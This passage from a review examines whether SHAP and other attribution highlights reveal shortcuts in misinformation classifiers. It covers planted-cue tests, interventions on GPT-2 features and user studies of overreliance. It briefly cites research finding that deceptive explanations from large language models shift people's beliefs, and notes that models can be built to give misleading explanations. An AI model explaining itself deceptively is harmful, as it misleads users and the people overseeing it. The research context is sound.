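Both detectors lost accuracy on unfamiliar outlets, and DistilBERT lost nearly all of its lead. They had therefore partly learned the names and style of particular sources. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, found without using highlights. It also adds to the doubts about the highlighted outlet names in SceneGraMMi's examples.

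Bašić and colleagues then checked SHAP against the logistic regression, whose weights can be read directly. They averaged the absolute SHAP values of each word or phrase over the whole dataset and compared the top 50 with the 50 largest weights. Only 18 appeared in both lists. The SHAP list left out "ap", "natural news", "breitbart", "cnn" and several other outlet names, and instead included function words such as "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight. The Russian agency "tass" ranked 3rd by weight but 30th by SHAP.

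The researchers conclude that SHAP fails to reveal the source bias and may be unsuitable for text, but their two lists measure different things. In a linear model, a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value in the article and its average value. A rare word with a large weight can therefore strongly affect the scores of a few articles and barely affect the rest.

An invented example shows how much the lists can differ. Suppose "breitbart" has a weight of 5 and appears in 1% of articles, each time with a value of 0.2. Its SHAP value is 0.99 in those articles and −0.01 elsewhere, so its average size is about 0.02. If "the" has a weight of 0.5 and typically lies 0.1 away from its average, its average size is 0.05. The dataset-wide list would rank "the" above "breitbart", but in an article that mentions Breitbart, "breitbart" would be about twenty times as bright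 as "the".

The study is therefore better evidence against averaged SHAP rankings than against highlights on single articles. A developer looking for source cues should search for words with large SHAP values in a few articles, or average each word's values only over the articles that contain it.

In several cases, the same word contributed most towards "reliable" in one article and most towards "unreliable" in another. The researchers call this impossible, but under the same formula it can happen in a linear model, because the word's absence or unusually low frequency pushes the score the other way.

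Some of their DistilBERT examples are harder to explain. In an article about figure skating, "skating" counted towards "unreliable" in the headline and towards "reliable" in the first sentence. The skater's name was dark red in the headline and uncoloured in the sentence. The model may treat headlines differently, or SHAP may have used too few samples. Deleting each occurrence separately and rerunning the detector would help to distinguish these explanations. Punctuation marks also made up 10 of the top 20 features in one article. They seemed more common when the model was wrong, but this is based on only a few dozen explanations.

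### Planted cues

Planting a cue removes most of the doubt about what a model uses. Delaunay added rules to the models' instructions, such as to rate a routine hospital note as urgent if it contained the code word "velvet". The table shows the share of code words among the top-ranked words, only for cases where the model followed the rule.

| Rule | Subtraction | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
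| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two, with both present | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three, with all present | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Two code words needed together | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| One code word beside a decoy | 96% | 100% | 100% |

KernelSHAP's advantage is clearest where any one of several code words is enough, which is good evidence that Shapley highlights can find a redundant cue. But the conditions were favourable, since each cue was a single word and the method used up to 512 masked copies. Each row also covers only 22 to 28 cases, and the models read the rule in their instructions instead of learning it from data.

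Interaction scores were still needed to distinguish cases where one code word was enough from cases where both were necessary. When any one of three words was enough, the scores identified all the redundant pairs in 57% of cases when calculated from probabilities and in 89% when calculated from log-odds, which magnify small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1.

In all of these cases, the experimenter knew which words to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to judge bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class.

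They then tested whether the classifier relied on the cue by adding the cue to images it had put in other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. Without this check, a highlight could be marked wrong for missing a cue that the model didn't use.

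Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations in three situations:

| Situation | Images | What they compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suspects the cue | With the cue | The faulty model's highlight and the cue's location | Highlights found tags and stripes, but did less well on blur |
| The user doesn't suspect it | Without the cue | Highlights from the faulty and normal models | The differences did not reliably reveal the fault |
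| False alarm | With the cue | Highlights from the normal and faulty models | Some highlights wrongly suggested that the normal model used the cue |

The middle row matters most for a moderator or developer browsing examples. A classifier may label every post with a certain logo "fake", but the highlight on a post without the logo can look ordinary because there is no logo to colour. To confirm the fault, someone has to choose posts that contain the logo and ask for the attribution towards "fake", which requires already suspecting the logo.

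The four attribution methods in the experiment all use gradients, so the results don't directly measure SHAP. False alarms might be rarer with Shapley values, because a region that never changes the score gets exactly zero, though sampling noise and the model's reaction to the masks could still give such a region some colour. The missing-logo problem applies to any method that scores only what is in the post.

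Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No explanation method helped participants detect the fault when they had not been warned about possible cues. When they had been warned, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only for a method that tests named concepts, and only when the cue was visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It also compares explanations from models with and without a cue. Such a comparison can show that the explanations carry information about the fault, but a moderator usually has no clean version of the classifier to compare against.

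### Attribution compared with direct interventions

Experimenters can also intervene inside a model instead of editing its input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sentences from film reviews. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break GPT-2's internal state into 32,768 features, most of them inactive in any one sentence. They then trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution.

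The researchers measured a feature's actual effect by switching it off or strengthening it inside GPT-2, then recording how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

In the main test of 116 features, the size of a feature's SHAP score correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of its effect when the researchers intervened on it. SHAP did no better than chance at ranking features by the direction of their effect. Yet SHAP and the two gradient methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 on the non-linear classifier. Agreement between attribution methods was therefore a poor guide to the effects of intervening, which is a problem for papers that cite agreement between SHAP and LIME as support.

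Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways whose effect they knew. After they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP scored a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time. After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, barely above chance. They suggest that SHAP did worse on deletions in this setting because a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

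These results don't carry over directly to highlighted posts. SHAP scored internal features rather than words or image regions. It explained a small classifier that read GPT-2's state, while the interventions were judged by their effect on GPT-2's own output, and the classifier and GPT-2 may use different features. Misinformation highlights avoid this mismatch because they explain the same classifier that the experimenter tests. However, a developer can change one internal feature at a time without creating a black square or a broken sentence. The altered state may still be just as unlike anything the model has produced before.

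### A planted-logo test for a multimodal classifier

An experimenter can combine the methods above to test a multimodal misinformation classifier. They add a small logo to the photographs of 90% of the fake training posts and 10% of the real ones, then train the classifier. They also train a control classifier on the same posts, but with the logo on half of each class, so that the logo does not predict whether a post is fake.

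Next, the experimenter adds the logo to test posts that the classifier had correctly labelled "real". If most of the verdicts change to "fake", the classifier relies on the logo. The control's verdicts should hardly change.

The experimenter then computes highlights for "fake" on test posts with the logo and counts how often the logo's patch ranks first. The count should include only posts where the logo clearly changes the score, for instance by at least 0.20. The experimenter can measure this change without masking, because the original photograph without the logo is still available. With 49 image patches and 10 caption tokens, a random ranking would put the logo's patch first in about 1 post in 59.

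The same count on the control classifier gives the false-alarm rate, which matters as much as the hit rate. Suppose that highlights correctly flag 80% of classifiers that rely on a logo but also wrongly flag 30% of those that don't. If 10 classifiers in 100 rely on a logo, the highlights will flag 8 of them and 27 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of the warnings will be correct.

Several variations would show where highlights stop working:

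- **Size and position:** A logo that fills a corner of one patch, or straddles two, may be harder to find than one that is a player of its own.
- **Number of masked copies:** Running the test with 100, 500 and 2,000 copies would show how many a single post needs.
- **A cue in the caption:** A planted phrase would show whether highlights find text cues and image cues equally often.
- **A cue in two parts:** Making posts fake when they have either the logo or a matching credit line, but not both, would recreate the cancelling-cue game in a trained classifier.
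- **A cue without a location:** Slightly blurring every fake photograph would leave no single region to highlight.

The people who read the highlights should not know which classifier has the planted cue, or the test will measure only whether they can confirm a suspicion. A successful result would apply only to similar cues and classifiers, since a visible logo is easy to detect. Siwek and colleagues point out that developers can also deliberately build models that give misleading explanations.

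## Experiments with people who see highlights

An explanation can please people without helping them understand the classifier or judge posts more accurately. Researchers measure satisfaction with ratings, understanding by asking people to predict the classifier's next output, and accuracy by comparing people's verdicts with the truth. They also need to examine the classifier's errors separately, because an explanation that makes people follow the classifier more often improves their verdicts when the classifier is right and worsens them when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance.

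In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to go through a queue of news stories, half of them fake, and share 12 they believed. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's verdict and confidence. Three more groups also saw explanations, either a heatmap of words, scores for related articles and their sources, or both. The researchers arranged the queue so the AI was wrong about one story in four.

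Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, had people rate eight articles for truthfulness, see an AI's rating, and then rate them again. One group saw only the AI's rating. A second also saw a readability score and highlights, with claims worth checking in yellow and emotional language in cyan. A third saw a written explanation instead. The researchers simulated the AI and added the highlights by hand.

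*XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (Lim and Perrault, 2023) comes closest to testing Shapley highlights. Participants judged 12 political headlines that carried a "true" or "false" label from a supposed automated fact-checker. Some saw only the label, while others also saw user comments, news excerpts, or a display in the style of SHAP, LIME or attention. The SHAP, LIME and attention displays were mock-ups with matching word scores.

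In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used written explanations. A language model judged eight claims, using two documents per claim that participants could open and read. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. The explanations either justified the verdict or described why the AI was uncertain, while a control text only repeated the verdict and its certainty.

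| Study | Participants | Where the explanations came from | Wrong AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohseni and colleagues | 201 crowdworkers | Attention weights and other model scores | 1 in 4 |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 406 crowdworkers, 27 journalists | People | 2 of 8 |
| Lim and Perrault | 180 crowdworkers | Mock-ups, real comments and news excerpts | Apparently none |
| Warren and colleagues | 208 crowdworkers | A language model, with light editing | 4 of 8 |

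None of the four experiments showed participants Shapley values computed from a working classifier, and none highlighted words and image regions together. Their results therefore apply to Shapley highlights only by analogy.

### Liking an explanation

People usually rate explanations well. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues rated the two kinds of explanation 3.88 and 3.80 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.32 for the control text. Crowdworkers in the 2024 experiment found the AI more useful and trusted it more when it came with highlights or a written explanation. In *Beyond Transparency*, a later analysis of the same experiment, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) report that 20.3% of people who saw only the AI's rating asked for more explanation, compared with 10.0% of those given highlights and 8.3% of those given written explanations.

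People's ratings of an explanation's usefulness are a poor guide to its quality. Warren and colleagues' participants rated a control text that gave no reasons at 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, not far below the 5.12 and 4.98 for the real explanations. Explanations also don't always increase trust. In *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that explanations sometimes made people less certain and less likely to agree with the classification.

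### Predicting the model

Before the last four stories, Mohseni and colleagues asked participants to guess whether the AI would label them "true" or "fake". People who had seen every kind of explanation guessed correctly 62.20% of the time, and people who had seen only word heatmaps 54.65%. Random guessing would give about 50%. The group with no explanations scored between these two groups, and no kind of explanation improved significantly on its score.

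The heatmaps did help people notice that the AI relied on keywords. In written comments, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned this, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only the AI's verdict. But knowing this doesn't tell people which way a particular word will push the next verdict. Shapley highlights do show direction, so they might have led to better guesses, though testing that would require a separate experiment.

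### Reaching correct verdicts

Of the stories that participants chose to share, 68.4% were true when participants had no AI and 75.05% were true when they had the AI with all its explanations. The difference was borderline statistically significant. Adding the explanations did not significantly improve on the AI's verdict alone, so the verdict may account for most of the difference.

In the 2024 experiment, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.82 after they saw the AI's rating, but this figure combines all three versions, including the one without explanations. Schmitt and colleagues credit written explanations with bringing crowdworkers close to journalists. Their main evidence is that the two groups differed significantly with highlights (p = 0.02) but not with written explanations (p = 0.32). Finding no significant difference is weak evidence when each version had at most about ten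 journalists. Directly comparing crowdworkers who had written explanations with those who had none would be more convincing. *Beyond Transparency* also reports that accuracy varied more from person to person with written explanations.

The SHAP-style display produced a clearer gain. Lim and Perrault scored answers from 1 (confidently wrong) to 4 (confidently right). The average was 3.49 with this display, 3.24 with the label alone, and 3.21 with the attention-style display, which used matching word scores. The mathematics of Shapley values can't explain the gap between the two displays, because no Shapley values were calculated. Lim and Perrault suggest that the SHAP style was more convincing because it showed whether each word counted for or against the headline, while the attention style used a single colour.

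It is also unclear whether the SHAP style made people better at telling true from false or just more likely to accept the fact-checker's labels. Lim and Perrault measured agreement with the fact-checker by comparing people's answers with the truth, which works only if the fact-checker was always right. If it was, a display that persuaded people to accept any label would have scored as well as one that improved their judgment.

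An AI's help may improve people's verdicts only while they have it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a month-long study of 67 people in which talking with a chatbot reduced belief in misinformation but did not build a lasting ability to detect it.

### Reliance when the AI is right and when it is wrong

The cleanest comparison comes from Warren and colleagues, who report how often people used the AI's verdict in each case.

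| | Control text | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Difference | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People used both right and wrong verdicts slightly more when the verdict was explained, and slightly less when the uncertainty was explained, but none of these differences was statistically significant. People could already tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, probably because they could read the evidence. The explanations made them less likely to open all of the evidence, which could matter more when an explanation misrepresents its sources. The experiment doesn't show how many claims people would have judged correctly, because "do more research" is not a verdict.

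*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) measured how often people reached correct verdicts on claims where a fact-checking AI was relatively unsure. Some kinds of assistance helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing people only the evidence and search results worked better. On claims the AI had judged correctly, this raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On claims the AI had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64.0% with this assistance and 61.5% without it, which is not a significant difference.

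Highlights add no outside evidence, so the gain from showing evidence may not carry over to them.

### A sensible highlight on a wrong verdict

Suppose the dam above Port Ellis really bursts, and a resident posts "Shocking scenes as dam bursts" with a genuine photograph. A classifier has learned that dramatic words are common in fake posts, so it gives this one a score of 0.85 for "fake". The highlight falls on "shocking" and "bursts".

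If the moderator had seen only the score, she might have called the water authority to check the warning about the dam. Instead, she sees the sensational words highlighted and removes a real warning, because she already believes that fake news tends to be sensational. The highlight is faithful, since those words did raise the score, but she wrongly treats it as evidence about the dam. She would probably have checked if the highlight had been on an uninformative word like "as".

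Highlights can help users spot errors only if they look less sensible when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 posts correctly, and 70% of its highlights look sensible whether it is right or wrong. Sensible highlights then accompany 56 right verdicts and 14 wrong ones. Users who accept only those verdicts will be right 80% of the time, the same as if they had accepted every verdict. If only 30% of the wrong verdicts had sensible highlights, there would be 6 instead of 14, and users would be right about 90% of the time. Developers could measure how often wrong verdicts come with sensible highlights, but they rarely publish highlights for their models' errors.

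Several experiments suggest that explanations can persuade people regardless of their quality. Lim and Perrault cite earlier work on deception detection by Lai and Tan, who found that even irrelevant details can make people follow a machine's prediction more often. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Highlights may well be less persuasive than these written explanations, because coloured words cannot make an argument.

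### Evidence that explanations reduce overreliance

Mohseni and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their word heatmaps. People who saw the heatmaps agreed with the AI 51% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other groups. The researchers argue that the heatmaps kept people from trusting the model too much by showing that it relied only on keywords.

The figures don't establish this, because they combine agreement with right verdicts and agreement with wrong ones. Out of 100 stories, the AI would be right on 75, and people's agreement with it would fall from about 70 stories to 51. People would make 19 more correct judgements if all the lost agreements were with wrong verdicts, and 19 fewer if all were with right ones. The paper doesn't report how accurately the heatmap group shared news, which would have helped settle this.

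This group also seems to have trusted the AI too little. They estimated its accuracy at 45.55%, but it was right 75% of the time. Someone who ignored the AI and judged 68% of stories correctly would agree with it about 59% of the time, if their errors were unrelated to the AI's. The heatmap group agreed with it less often.

Stronger support comes from a study that did not involve news. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) presents evidence from maze-solving tasks that explanations can make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. But in a maze, a person can check a suggested route against the walls. A highlight allows a similar check only when the evidence is in the post itself, as with a badly edited photograph.

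### Lay readers and journalists

Journalists in the 2024 experiment started out more accurate and gained almost nothing from the AI. Their accuracy was 0.88 alone and 0.89 with its help, while the AI scored 0.75. They also trusted the AI less than crowdworkers did when it gave no explanation or showed highlights. With written explanations, the two groups' trust did not differ significantly.

On the two articles that the AI had rated wrongly, both groups became less accurate after seeing its rating, though journalists moved towards the wrong rating less than crowdworkers did. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations led to overreliance, especially among crowdworkers, but their published results for these articles combine all three versions, so the wrong rating might have misled people just as much without an explanation. The researchers chose a clearly true and a clearly fake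 article to make the errors easier to spot, and people may rely on the AI more when an article is harder to judge.

The paper attributes the journalists' resistance partly to higher media literacy, but its table shows that crowdworkers rated their own media literacy slightly higher on the questionnaire (an average of 5.73 out of 7, against 5.67 for journalists). Experience with checking news seems a likelier explanation, though 27 journalists are too few to say much about the profession. Professional fact-checkers may also be more cautious about such tools from the start, since *Show Me the Work* (2025) notes that they report broad scepticism about AI and automation.

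### Posts with text and images

So far, most experiments on out-of-context posts have given people a verdict explained in words. In *SNIFFER* (2024), ten people judged posts before and after reading an AI's verdict and explanation. When they had first mistaken an out-of-context post for a real one, they changed their minds 87% of the time. This shows that the AI's output could persuade people when its verdict was correct.

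In *MAD-Sherlock* (2024), thirty people judged ten image-caption pairs, saw the AI's analysis and judged them again. When the AI called a misleading pair genuine, six people abandoned a correct answer. No group saw the AI's verdict without its reasoning, so the verdict alone may have changed their minds.

Highlighting both words and image regions could mislead people more than highlighting either alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring, describes earlier research in which wrong visual and written explanations misled people doubly when they appeared together, while conflicting ones made people question the AI. If a classifier wrongly flagged a genuine flood photograph from Port Ellis, highlights on the word "flood" and on the floating cars could look like two pieces of evidence that support each other, even if each came from a separate shortcut.
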